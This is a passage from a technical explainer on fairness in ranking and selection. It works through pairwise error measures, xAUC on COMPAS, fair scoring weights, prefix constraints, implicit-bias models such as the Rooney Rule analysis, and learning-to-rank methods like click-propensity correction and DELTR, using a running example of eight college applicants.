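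Within-group equal accuracy compares accuracy(women > women) with accuracy(men > men). Narasimhan and colleagues recommend using it alone when labels that compare items from different groups are unreliable. For example, sports fans rate sports videos carefully and cooks do the same for cooking videos, but few people can say whether a given sports video is better than a given cooking video. Measuring accuracy within groups can also reveal damage done by fairness methods. *Reranking individuals* (2024), a study of fair classifiers, found that one method left the order within each group essentially random on two standard datasets.

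Kuhlman and colleagues count errors somewhat differently. Their Rank Equality error for a group is the number of wrongly ordered mixed pairs that favour it, divided by all mixed pairs. In the score order this is 3/16 for the men and 0 for the women. They model it on equalized odds, treating an undeserved high place as a false positive. Dividing by all mixed pairs can make the error look small when one group really is stronger. Suppose the marks are right, so that the woman is better in only four of the 16 mixed pairs, and a ranker puts all the men first. The men's Rank Equality error is then only 0.25, although the ranker has wrongly ordered every pair in which the woman is better.

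Their Rank Calibration error is the share of wrongly ordered pairs among all pairs that include a member of the group. They present it as a counterpart of calibration, which requires, for example, that about 90 of every 100 cases with a predicted chance of 90% turn out positive. In practice it is closer to an overall error rate. For the score order it is 3/22 for both groups, since each of the three wrong pairs contains one man and one woman. The groups look equally treated, although every mistake placed a woman below a man she should have been above. A list that reverses the true order also passes, because both groups have an error of 1.

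### Weighing mistakes by their size

All these counts treat a near miss and a gross error alike. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a group-conditioned weighted Kemeny distance instead, which is

D(G) = √( sum of (tᵢ − tⱼ)² over wrongly ordered pairs ÷ sum of (tᵢ − tⱼ)² over all pairs )

Here t is true skill, and both sums cover only pairs with at least one member of G. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect order to 1 for a reversed one. The error difference is the other group's distance minus the privileged group's.

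For the score order, the wrong pairs have true gaps of 2 points (c and d), 1 point (e and f) and 1 point (l and o), so the numerator is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 for both groups. Each group's denominator is the sum of squared gaps over the mixed pairs, which is 240, plus the sum over the group's own pairs, which is 100 for women and 140 for men. The distance is √(6/340) = 0.133 for women and √(6/380) = 0.126 for men, so the error difference is only 0.007.

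The near-zero difference is misleading because, as with Rank Calibration, mistakes between groups count against both groups. Mistakes within one group do affect the difference. In the order b, o, c, k, e, f, l, d, women hold every second place but stand in reverse order of merit, and their distance is 0.80 while the men's is 0.56. An error difference near zero is therefore little evidence of whether one group has pushed the other down, which is a reason to read it alongside a measure of exposure, as Ahnert and colleagues do.

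### Risk scores and the xAUC

Often the truth is only a yes or a no, such as whether a defendant reoffended. The usual measure of a score's quality is then the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduce a version that crosses group lines:

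xAUC(A, B) = P(a random positive case from A scores above a random negative case from B)

xAUC stands for "cross-area under the curve". The curve plots A's true positive rate against B's false positive rate as the cutoff for acceptance moves from high to low. If a score meets equalized odds at every cutoff, the positive cases of both groups have the same distribution of scores, as do the negative cases, so xAUC(A, B) equals xAUC(B, A). Equal xAUCs do not guarantee equalized odds, however, because two different curves can enclose the same area. Cui and colleagues report that *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) objects to AUC-based rules for this reason and proposes a stricter rule that pushes the groups' score distributions together.

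Kallus and Zhou applied their measure to the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The company behind it replied, among other things, that the AUC was about the same within each group. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on 6,167 records from the case, with high scores meaning low risk. Its AUC was also similar within each group, and slightly higher among Black defendants (0.737) than white defendants (0.701). But in pairs of a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a white defendant who reoffended violently, the model scored the Black defendant as safer only 60.4% of the time. With the races exchanged, it scored the white defendant as safer 81.3% of the time.

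The gap does not settle the dispute. The model was well calibrated, so a given score meant about the same risk in both groups, and such a model tends to produce an xAUC gap when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling the gap unfair assumes that people who did not reoffend should face the same risk of being misranked whatever their race. They closed most of the gap by stretching one group's scores without changing the order within that group. This brought the two xAUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered the overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. Cui and colleagues prove that two groups can always be interleaved so that their xAUCs are nearly equal, without changing the order within either group. If one group has 100 positive and 100 negative cases, the gap can be reduced to 0.01 or less.

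### Passing one test and failing the other

Three orders of the eight applicants show how much results for equal shares and equal error can differ. The table gives two checks of each order, one assuming that the marks are right and the other assuming that the women's marks are three points too low.

| | Score order: b, c, d, e, f, k, l, o | Even pairs: d, b, c, f, k, e, l, o | Women reversed: b, o, c, k, e, f, l, d |
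|---|---|---|---|
| Man above woman, of 16 pairs | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Women have half of every prefix, rounded down | no | yes | yes |
| Marks right: correct when the woman is better | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Marks right: correct when the man is better | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Women's marks too low: correct when the woman is better | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Women's marks too low: correct when the man is better | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
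| Correct pairs among the women | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

If the marks are right, the score order fails both share measures but makes no errors, while the "even pairs" order passes both and misplaces a third of the better men. The third order passes the prefix rule but fails every error measure under either assumption about the marks. Counting places cannot detect these errors, because the count is the same whichever woman is second.

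Kuhlman and colleagues found the same conflict in real data when they tested re-ranking methods on German credit records. Among the top 100, with people under 25 as the protected group, the gap in Rank Parity was 0.25 before correction. FA\*IR, the binomial method, reduced it to 0.03, as did a method that matches the two groups' score distributions. The gap in Rank Equality rose from 0 to 0.27 and 0.33 respectively. But the "true" order was the original credit ranking, so the starting error was zero by construction and any change counted as a mistake. The audit therefore measures how far the methods depart from the credit scores, and cannot show whether the scores were fair.

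Narasimhan and colleagues simulated 5,000 searches, so they knew for certain which candidates were relevant. Each search had one relevant candidate among eleven, and about a tenth of candidates belonged to a minority group. An ordinary model had an overall pairwise accuracy of 0.92 and a gap of 0.28 between the two cross-group accuracies. Re-ranking its output with Singh and Joachims's method, which balances exposure, halved the gap to 0.14 and lowered overall accuracy to 0.88. Training the model under a limit on the gap itself reduced the gap to 0.01 and overall accuracy to 0.86.

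### A test on a live recommender

The best-known use of pairwise accuracy outside the laboratory is at Google. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied a large recommender in daily use, with users' clicks as the ground truth. Ordinary click records were unsuitable because they carry position bias and contain no data on items the system never showed. So for a small fraction of requests, the system showed two randomly chosen relevant items in positions two and three, in random order. Whenever a user clicked one, the researchers recorded which it was and how much the user engaged with it afterwards.

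"Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons" defines pairwise accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one. It compares this accuracy between groups at the same level of engagement after the click, so that clickbait does not count as quality. It then splits the measure into intra-group accuracy, for pairs from the same group, and inter-group accuracy, for pairs from different groups. The paper shows why the split matters with an example of three items from group A and three from group B. In the list A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 the user clicks A1, and in the list A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 the user clicks B1. In both lists the clicked item ranks above two of the other five, but A1 ranks above two of the three items from the other group, while B1 ranks above none.

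The recommender scored items one at a time, and the team wanted to keep it that way. They added a penalty to the training loss equal to the absolute correlation between two quantities computed for each random pair. The first is the margin by which the model scores the clicked item above the unclicked one, and the second is +1 if the clicked item belongs to the subgroup of interest and −1 if the unclicked item does. If the margin tends to be larger when the clicked item is from one group, the two quantities correlate and the loss rises. The team could not re-rank the finished list because they knew the group of only a small percentage of items.

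Beutel and colleagues did not identify the subgroup, which made up about 0.2% of all items. They withheld the absolute accuracies as sensitive and reported how much higher accuracy was for other items than for the subgroup.

| Advantage of items outside the subgroup | Production model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Pairs from different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Pairs from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |

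The penalty nearly closed the gap it targeted, partly by lowering accuracy for the other items, but did not change the gap within groups. That gap seems to come largely from subgroup items being so similar that they are hard to tell apart, since it disappeared when the team removed very similar pairs. Overall user engagement did not change in most of the live tests, though the subgroup was so small that a large effect would have been surprising.

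The production model had ranked subgroup items above others about as often as users preferred them, but with the penalty it did so more often than users preferred them. Beutel and colleagues trace this to a general conflict between pairwise fairness and calibration. Suppose users click 60% of the items from group A and 40% of those from group B, and a model gives every item its group's average. Its predictions are calibrated, and the mean squared error is 0.24 for both groups. But it ranks every item from A above every item from B, so it is right whenever the user wanted the A item and wrong whenever the user wanted the B item.

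### Where a true order could come from

In the applicants' table, the error depends on which marks are treated as the truth. The score order has no errors when checked against the original marks, but it ranks three of the seven better women too low when checked against the corrected marks. A ranker trained on biased labels will look fair when it is tested against the same labels.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examine this problem in the COMPAS data, where the labels record arrests rather than offences. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. Fogliato and colleagues ask what would follow if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. If these hidden reoffenders were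 12% of the white group, the true reoffending rates would be equal across races. In that case, for most assumptions about how the hidden reoffenders scored, the gaps in error rates were larger than those in the arrest data, although many people expected them to vanish. If most of the hidden reoffenders had low risk scores, for example, the tool missed even more white reoffenders than the records show. The xAUC figures of 0.604 and 0.813 rely on labels from the same records, so they are open to the same doubt.

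Better sources of truth all have limits. A college can wait for its students' results, but it gets none for the applicants it turned away. Random pairs like those at Google remove the influence of the previous ranking, but clicks still reflect users' preferences, including any prejudices. In a simulation the true order is known, but the population is invented. Ahnert and colleagues found few real datasets with both a true order and human comparisons, and used photographs of people whose ages are on record. Kuhlman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a truly fair reference ranking may not exist, but say that assuming one still lets an auditor call one list fairer than another. That judgment holds only relative to the chosen reference.

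*Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) treats each combination of a search and an item as a separate yes-or-no decision, so it can use fairness rules from classification, whether or not they rely on relevance labels. It suggests using parity when the labels may be biased, since parity doesn't use them. But without labels, there is no way to check whether the better candidates came first.

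*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) points out that when group labels are wrong, equalising error between the recorded groups does not guarantee equal error between the real groups. This holds even if the true order is known perfectly.

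## Score-based ranking: the score is given

Score-based ranking involves no training, so a college that dislikes the order has to change the scores, the formula behind them or the finished list. The individual marks that add up to the eight applicants' scores show how much depends on which of these it changes.

| Applicant | Grades | Verbal test | Maths test | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b (man) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
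| c (man) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| d (woman) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| e (man) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| f (woman) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| k (woman) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| l (man) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| o (woman) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

### Changing the scores

Grades account for 0.5 of the three-point gap between the men's and the women's average sums, the verbal test for 0.75 and the maths test for 1.75. Correcting the whole gap gives f the fourth interview instead of e. If the officer trusts the grades and corrects only the two tests, f still beats e, by 10.5 to 10. But if the officer corrects only the maths test, f reaches 9.75 and e keeps the interview.

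Zehlike and colleagues describe CIF-Rank, a method that requires the analyst to state such choices in a causal diagram. In their example, a moving company ranks job applicants by an overall score. Gender and race affect the score both directly and through a weight-lifting test. The company may decide that gender can legitimately affect the score through the test, because the job requires lifting, but that race cannot. CIF-Rank then estimates the score each applicant would have had as a member of one chosen subgroup, such as Black women, and sorts everyone by those scores. The ranking depends heavily on the diagram, and the analyst cannot determine from the scores alone which paths are legitimate.

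### Changing the formula

Cai (2025) argues in *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* that the legal risk of adjusting results after scoring is a reason to change the weights instead. The same formula then applies to everyone, and the college uses group labels only when choosing it.

*Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that searches for scoring weights that satisfy a fairness rule. In its example, a college gives equal weight to school grades and SAT scores, and finds 150 women among its top 500 applicants when it expected at least 200. The system suggests weights of 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the SAT, which meet the target and are close to the original ones. The fairness rule can be any test that gives a yes or no for an ordered list.

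The search relies on the fact that two candidates can swap places only at weights that give them equal scores. Asudeh and colleagues call this point an ordering exchange. Suppose the college uses only two attributes, grades and the average of the two test marks:

score = w × grades + (1 − w) × test average

The original sum corresponds to w = 1/3. Applicant b has 4 for grades and 5 for tests, and d has 5 and 3. They tie when 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5w + 3(1 − w), which gives w = 2/3. Among the 28 pairs of applicants, only two others change order between w = 0 and w = 1: d and e at 0.2, and b and c at 0.6. In every other pair, one applicant is at least as good on both attributes. The system sorts these three values of w and goes through the resulting intervals in order, checking the fairness rule once in each.

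| Weight on grades | Order | Woman in the top two? | Women in the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | b, c, e, d, f, k, l, o | no | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | b, c, d, e, f, k, l, o | no | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.67 | c, b, d, e, f, k, l, o | no | 1 |
| 0.67 to 1 | c, d, b, e, f, k, l, o | yes | 1 |

If the rule requires a woman in the top two, the nearest acceptable weight on grades is 2/3, twice the original. Asudeh and colleagues measure nearness by the angle between the old and new weights, which is about 37 degrees here. Weighting the two tests separately allows a smaller change. Candidate d has one more verbal point than c and two fewer maths points, so any formula that weights the verbal test more than twice as heavily as the maths test ranks d above c.

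No weights can reliably give women two of the four interviews unless some weight is negative. Applicant e equals or beats f on all three marks, so f cannot score higher than e with non-negative weights. If grades get all the weight, e and f tie, and their order depends on the tie-break. Cai argues that failing to find fair weights nearby is useful information, because it may mean that the principle behind the formula needs rethinking.

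The search can also be used for unfair ends. Asudeh and colleagues recall that American colleges once gave family ties to alumni a high weight to hold down the number of Jewish students. A formula that applies the same rule to everyone can therefore be chosen for its effect on a group.

With two attributes and n candidates there are at most n(n − 1)/2 exchanges, and after the sweep the system can answer each new query with a quick binary search. The search is much harder with three or more attributes. Cai proves that in this case an algorithm whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates is unlikely to exist. The worst cases seem to be uncommon in practice, though, and Cai's algorithms ran up to several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones on real data.

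Ties are a further problem, because the nearest fair weights lie on the edge of a fair region, where two candidates have equal scores. At exactly w = 2/3, b and d tie for second place, and a slightly lower weight drops d to third. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) therefore proposes judging new weights by how much of the original total score the selected candidates lose. In the applicants' case, every weight between 2/3 and 1 selects c and d and so gives the same loss, and the college can choose a weight well inside the region, such as 0.8. The paper also shows that with many protected groups the problem is NP-hard even with two attributes, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The difficulty is in choosing among the candidates tied at the cutoff so that all the groups' limits are met at once.

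Pelegrina and Pelissari assume that nobody knows the right weights. Their method draws weights at random many times, ranks the candidates each time, and records how often each candidate lands in each place, with fairer rankings counting for more. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely and all rankings count equally, d's average place is 2.87. Counting rankings double when they have a woman in the top two improves it to 2.65, but b's average is still better, at 2.05, so a final list sorted by average place has d third. Counting fairer rankings for more therefore doesn't guarantee that the final list is fair.

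### Changing the outcome

A college that must meet a fixed rule can leave the scores and weights alone and look for the best list the rule allows. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, state this as an optimisation problem. Let W(i, j) be the value of putting candidate i in place j, for example the candidate's score divided by log₂(j + 1). The task is to

maximise the sum of W(i, j) over the filled places, subject to L(k, g) ≤ number of members of group g in the first k places ≤ U(k, g) for every k and g

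where L and U are lower and upper limits that the user sets. The rule that women must hold half of every prefix, rounded down, is a set of lower limits of this kind.

With two groups, a minimum for women is also a maximum for men, here at most one man in the first two places, two in the first four, and so on. A simple procedure fills the list from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring candidate whose group still has room. It takes b, skips c for d, takes c, skips e for f, and ends with b, d, c, f, e, k, l, o. Celis and colleagues prove that a fast greedy method finds the best list when each candidate belongs to one group and there are only upper limits, provided that better candidates gain at least as much as weaker ones from moving up. FA\*IR builds its list similarly, with minimums from the binomial test.

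When groups overlap and a candidate can belong to three or more (by sex, ethnicity and age, say), even deciding whether any list meets the limits is NP-hard. Celis and colleagues give a fast approximation algorithm for the case where there are only upper limits and enough candidates of each kind. When each candidate belongs to at most three groups, it guarantees at least one fifth of the best possible value, but may exceed the limits by up to a factor of two. They expect it to do better on real data than in the worst case.

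Among the applicants, replacing e with f lowers the top four's total score from 47 to 45, a small loss of about 4%. If the score in each place is divided by log₂(place + 1), the total falls from 31.4 to 30.5, and moving d above c lowers it to 30.4.

The college adopted the rule because the women's marks might be too low, but this loss is calculated from those same marks, which is a serious weakness. The next table recalculates the loss under different assumptions about the marks.

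| Assumption about the marks | True total with e | True total with f |
|---|---|---|
| All marks are right | 47 | 45 |
| Women's sums are 3 points too low | 50 | 51 |
| Women's sums are true values divided by 1.4 | 51.4 | 52.6 |

The factor 1.4 is the ratio of the men's average to the women's. Replacing e with f raises the true total whenever the factor is above 1.25, because f's 8 points, multiplied by the factor, then exceed e's 10. Under such assumptions, the constraint improves the shortlist.

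### When reserving a place raises quality

The officer would need to know the factor to be sure of a gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, ask when reserving a place produces a gain on average, before anyone has seen the candidates. They study the Rooney Rule, which the American National Football League adopted in 2002. It required teams hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate, and many companies later adopted versions of it. Critics worry that it makes firms interview weaker candidates.

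In the model, n candidates belong to a majority group and αn to a minority, with α at most 1. Each candidate's true potential is drawn from the same power law for both groups, in which the chance that a potential exceeds t is t^−(1+δ). When δ is small, a few candidates are far better than the rest, as with citation counts or record sales. The hiring committee sees the majority's potentials correctly but divides the minority's by a bias factor β greater than 1. It then picks the k candidates who look best as finalists. The rule has an effect only if all the finalists come from the majority, in which case the best minority candidate replaces the lowest-ranked finalist.

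The calculation is simplest when the bias is so strong that the committee puts every majority candidate first. Let k be 2 and let M be the expected potential of the best majority candidate. For large n, the second-best majority candidate has an expected potential of M × δ/(1 + δ), and the best minority candidate has M × α^(1/(1+δ)). Reserving a place therefore raises the expected total if

α > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1+δ)

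The minority must be more than a quarter of the majority's size when δ = 1, but 7% is enough when δ = 0.1. Under a power law, the gap between the very best candidate and the next is large, so the best of a small group can beat the runner-up of a large one.

For a finite bias factor and two finalists, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that reserving a place helps, for large n, exactly when φ > 1, where

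φ = α^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−s) × (1 + s/(1 + c))] ÷ [s × (1 + c)^(−1−s)]

with s = δ/(1 + δ) and c = α × β^−(1+δ). The value of φ rises with β, so for given α and δ there is at most one threshold that the bias must exceed. With δ = 1 and groups of equal size, the threshold is about 1.85. If the minority is half as large, it is about 2.9. If it is a quarter as large or smaller, no amount of bias makes the rule pay. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if reserving one place helps with k finalists, it helps with k + 1. They find the large-n formula accurate to about 1% with only 50 majority candidates.

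With a minority half the size of the majority, δ = 1 and a bias factor of 3, the replacement is truly better than the person replaced in only about half of the cases where the rule changes the two finalists. The average effect is still positive because the gains tend to be larger than the losses.

These results assume that both groups draw their potential from the same distribution, a mathematical form of the "we're all equal" view. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend this as the natural case to understand first, and argue that in many settings real differences between groups seem small compared with the effects of bias. If the majority's distribution really were better, a reserved place could lower quality even with a large bias factor. The model also assumes that bias changes judgements by a constant factor. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) instead studies the case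 where evaluators' estimates are noisier for one group than for another.

### From a shortlist to a ranking

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends the model to ordered lists, where each position has a weight that decreases down the list. For a candidate who belongs to several groups, the model multiplies the groups' bias factors together.

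Their first theorem shows that for any set of true values, there are minimum numbers per prefix that fully correct the ranking, however strong the bias. The minimum for each group is the number of its members in the same prefix of the true ranking. This works because the bias does not change the order within a group, so reserving enough places for each group is sufficient to select the right people.

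If the women's sums are again 3 points too low, and the ties between b and d and between e and k are broken in the men's favour, the true order is b, d, c, f, e, k, o, l. Its prefixes contain 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 women. Sorting by the biased sums with these counts as minimums gives the true order. Requiring women to make up at least half of every prefix, rounded down, gives the same order except that it puts l above o in the last two places.

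Nobody knows the true ranking, but the second theorem gives a substitute when there are two groups whose true values come from the same continuous distribution. Group membership is then unrelated to merit, so the true top k is like a random draw from the pool. Its expected number of minority members is k times their share of the pool, whatever the distribution. The third theorem concerns a simple rule that requires this share in every prefix and can be applied without knowing the bias factor. The rule recovers nearly all the lost value if true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weights of the places fall slowly enough and the list is no longer than either group. With the usual logarithmic discount, the relative shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n for a list of n places.

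Celis and colleagues tested the idea on the scores of 384,977 candidates in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. In one experiment they treated the scores as true and simulated an employer who ranks 100 of 1,000 applicants and multiplies the women's scores by 1/4, 1/2 or 1. They required every prefix of the ranking to contain a minimum share of women, which they varied from 0 to one half. When the employer was biased, minimums up to the women's share of the applicants raised the true value of the ranking, and the best minimum brought it close to the optimum. When the employer was unbiased, the minimums lowered it only slightly unless they were very strict.

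Another experiment assumed that the exam understates women's ability. The average score was 30.8 for men and 21.2 for women. To estimate true scores, Celis and colleagues stretched the women's scores until the averages matched. They then filled 10,000 places by the original scores, with a minimum share of women in every prefix. Minimums between 11% and 19.4% raised the average true score of those admitted, and 15% was best. Women made up about a quarter of the candidates, so the proportional minimum derived from the second theorem was too high. This is probably because the theorem assumes identical score distributions, whereas the women's corrected scores were still less spread out than the men's (a standard deviation of about 42 against 52), which left fewer women at the very top.

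Since 2018 the institutes have added places for women, so that women make up at least 14% of each course without taking places from men. In the simulation, extra places that took women's share above 10% lowered the average true score, though Celis and colleagues note that the policy was not meant to maximise that average. Both experiments add the bias artificially, so they show what a minimum can repair if the bias exists. They are not evidence that the real exam scores are biased.

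### Losses within groups

A minimum share leaves each group's own order intact when there is one set of separate groups, but it may not when groups overlap. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) gives an example with twelve candidates for a committee of four.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
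| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. The highest-scoring committee that meets these requirements is A, B, G and K, with a total of 373. It includes the best man and the best white candidate but not the best woman (C), the best Black candidates (E and F) or the best Asian candidates (I and J). G and K each meet two requirements, which leaves room for another high-scoring white man. Choosing A, C, E and K instead lowers the total by only one point and includes the best woman and a top-scoring Black candidate. The constraints tend to hurt the strongest members of low-scoring groups, because skipping them lowers the total score least.

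Yang and colleagues measure this loss in two ways. The first divides a group's lowest accepted score by its highest rejected score. The second is calculated for each accepted member of the group, dividing the total score of accepted members who scored at least as high by the total score of everyone in the group who did. The lowest of these ratios is the group's value. For women, the second measure is 0.32 with the first committee and 0.40 with the alternative. To balance the losses, they make the worst-off group's value as high as possible, then the next worst-off group's, and so on.

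They tested this on 5,110 people from an American health survey, ranked by how many times they had used medical care, and on 51 computer science departments, ranked by publications. In the health data, proportional minimums by race and age reduced the total score by 28% to 34%, far more than the 4% in the admissions example. Balancing the losses between groups reduced it by a further 1% to 7%. American Indian and young people had fared worst before the balancing, which greatly improved the figures for American Indian people but somewhat worsened those for white people. For the departments, the minimums reduced the total score by 11% to 20%, and balancing reduced it by at most another 9%.

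Meeting separate minimums for women and for Black candidates does not guarantee places for Black women. Cai's 2026 formulation lets the user treat an intersection like this as a group with its own limits, and *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for intersectional constraints when evaluators are biased. However, each extra group adds limits, which makes it harder to find a list that meets them all. Balancing also relies on the scores to identify the best members of each group. If the bias is stronger against some women than others, a less qualified woman may get the reserved place, and a minimum for women as a whole cannot correct that.

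## Learning to rank: features and labelled examples are given

In learning to rank, the training data usually consist of many lists of labelled candidates, each for one query, such as a search phrase, a job opening or the question of who would do well in an engineering degree. The model scores each candidate from features such as marks, and training adjusts the model's weights until ranking by score comes close to ranking by label.

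### Measuring a ranker's mistakes

Training minimises a quantity called the loss. A pointwise loss compares each score with that candidate's label, for instance by squaring the difference. A pairwise loss compares the scores of two candidates at a time and grows when the better one does not score clearly higher. A listwise loss compares all the scores in a list with all the labels at once.

ListNet is a well-known listwise method, which Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, set out step by step. It first turns the scores s of a list into each candidate's probability of taking first place:

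P(i) = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

It does the same with the labels. The loss is then

L = − the sum, over all candidates i, of P_label(i) × log P_score(i)

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

The two test applicants, d (labelled 8) and l (labelled 6), show how the losses differ. The pairwise loss here is the amount by which d's lead over l falls short of one point.

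| Predicted scores for d and l | Resulting order | Squared error | Pairwise loss | ListNet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 and 7 | l, d (wrong) | 3.25 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| 4 and 3 | d, l (right) | 25 | 0 | 0.43 |

Squared error can be much lower for predictions that put items in the wrong order than for predictions that order them correctly. *A Pre-processing Method for Fairness in Ranking* (Sonoda, 2021) gives this as the main reason pairwise methods usually do better than pointwise ones. A pointwise loss also gives too much influence to queries with many candidates.

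After training, researchers measure quality on lists the model has not seen, often with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). NDCG adds up the labels, each weighted by the attention its position gets, and divides by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. In a short list, the score can be high even when the order is completely reversed. For example, putting l above d still scores 0.94.

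### What features add and what they carry

The features a ranker uses to place new applicants also carry information about group membership. Every man among the eight applicants has a 4 or 5 in maths and every woman has a 2 or 3, so the maths column still identifies each applicant's sex after the sex column is deleted.

The next table shows the simplest kind of model, a weighted sum chosen to minimise squared error on the six training applicants (b, c, e, f, k and o), and the labels it predicts for d and l.

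| Features in the model | Squared error in training | Prediction for d (label 8) | Prediction for l (label 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 30.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Grades and maths | 30.6 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Maths | 33.7 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Grades and sex | 21.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

Adding sex to grades cuts the training error by almost a third but puts d and l in the wrong order. The fitted model gives grades no weight because, among the three women in the training set, the one with the lowest grade (o) has the highest label, which cancels out the opposite pattern among the men. The model therefore predicts 8.3 for every man and 4.3 for every woman. The model that uses only maths also puts d and l in the wrong order, even though it has no column for sex.

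With so few people, sampling accidents like the one that left d out of the training data are fairly common. Of the 28 ways to hold back two of the eight applicants, three leave a training set in which no woman has a higher label than any man. More data makes this less likely, but a group with only a few members in a large dataset faces the same risk.

The labels can also be wrong. Sonoda assumes that every pair of candidates has a true, unbiased label and that the recorded label is a distorted version of it. For any fairness rule that can be written as a linear constraint on the model's predictions, Sonoda proves that suitable weights on the training pairs make training on the recorded labels equivalent to training on the true ones. The method searches for these weights by alternating between training a model and adjusting them. Sonoda defines "unbiased" labels as those that satisfy the chosen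 fairness rule, so the method can enforce the rule but cannot be used to test whether the groups really differ.

### Correcting clicks for position

Many services have no expert labels and train on clicks instead. Suppose a job site shows candidate b first and candidate c second to 1,000 recruiters. Both candidates would suit every recruiter, but only 63% look at second place. Then b gets 1,000 clicks and c gets 630. A model trained on these clicks learns to score candidates similar to b higher and ranks them at the top, where they get still more clicks.

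Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this by dividing each click by the probability that a reader looked at that place, which they call its propensity. Let r be 1 if a candidate is relevant to a reader and 0 otherwise, and let p be the propensity of the candidate's place. In the simplest model, the reader clicks (c = 1) exactly when the candidate is relevant and the reader looks. The expected value of a weighted click is then

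E[c ÷ p] = (p × r) ÷ p = r

so the position cancels out. Each of c's 630 clicks counts as 1/0.63, or about 1.59, which brings the total back to 1,000. To judge a new ranking, Joachims and colleagues add up rank ÷ p over the clicked candidates, where rank is the candidate's place in the new list. On average this equals the sum of the ranks of all the relevant candidates, and the model learns to make that sum small.

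The method also works when readers sometimes click carelessly. Suppose readers who look at a candidate click with probability h if the candidate is relevant and with a smaller probability g if not. The expected weighted click becomes g + (h − g) × r. The term g adds the same amount to every ranking, because the ranks of a list always have the same sum, so the best ranking does not change.

*To Model or to Intervene* (2019) sets out the method assuming that the propensities are known, but a real search engine has to estimate them. Joachims and colleagues do this by occasionally swapping the top result with one further down and comparing how often people click the same result in each position. The method needs only the ratios between the propensities at different positions.

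Joachims and colleagues tested the method on simulated clicks, where the tenth result had a 10% chance of being seen and a third of all clicks fell on irrelevant results. An ordinary pairwise ranker hardly improved with more clicks. The weighted version approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete expert ratings, in line with the proof that *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) cites. But with few clicks the ordinary ranker was better, because a rare click far down the list gets a very large weight. Capping the weights helped. Overestimating how likely users were to see low-ranked results did little harm, but underestimating it could be harmful. Joachims and colleagues also trained the weighted ranker on 21 days of clicks from a live search engine for scientific articles, and it significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranker.

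A candidate whom nobody has seen has a propensity of zero, so no weighting can recover that candidate's merit. The correction removes only the effect of position, so if recruiters avoid women's profiles, the weighted clicks will still reflect that. Yadav, Du and Joachims (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions*, add that even a ranker trained on corrected clicks may distribute exposure unfairly, since sorting can turn a tiny difference in merit into a large difference in attention. Their method, FULTR, combines the click correction with a limit on unfair exposure during training.

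### DELTR: adding an exposure gap to the loss

DELTR, the method of Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo, adds a penalty to the ListNet loss:

loss = L + γ × max(0, exposure of the non-protected group − exposure of the protected group)²

Exposure here is a group's average probability of being ranked first, multiplied by the attention that first place gets. The parameter γ sets the weight given to the gap in exposure between groups.

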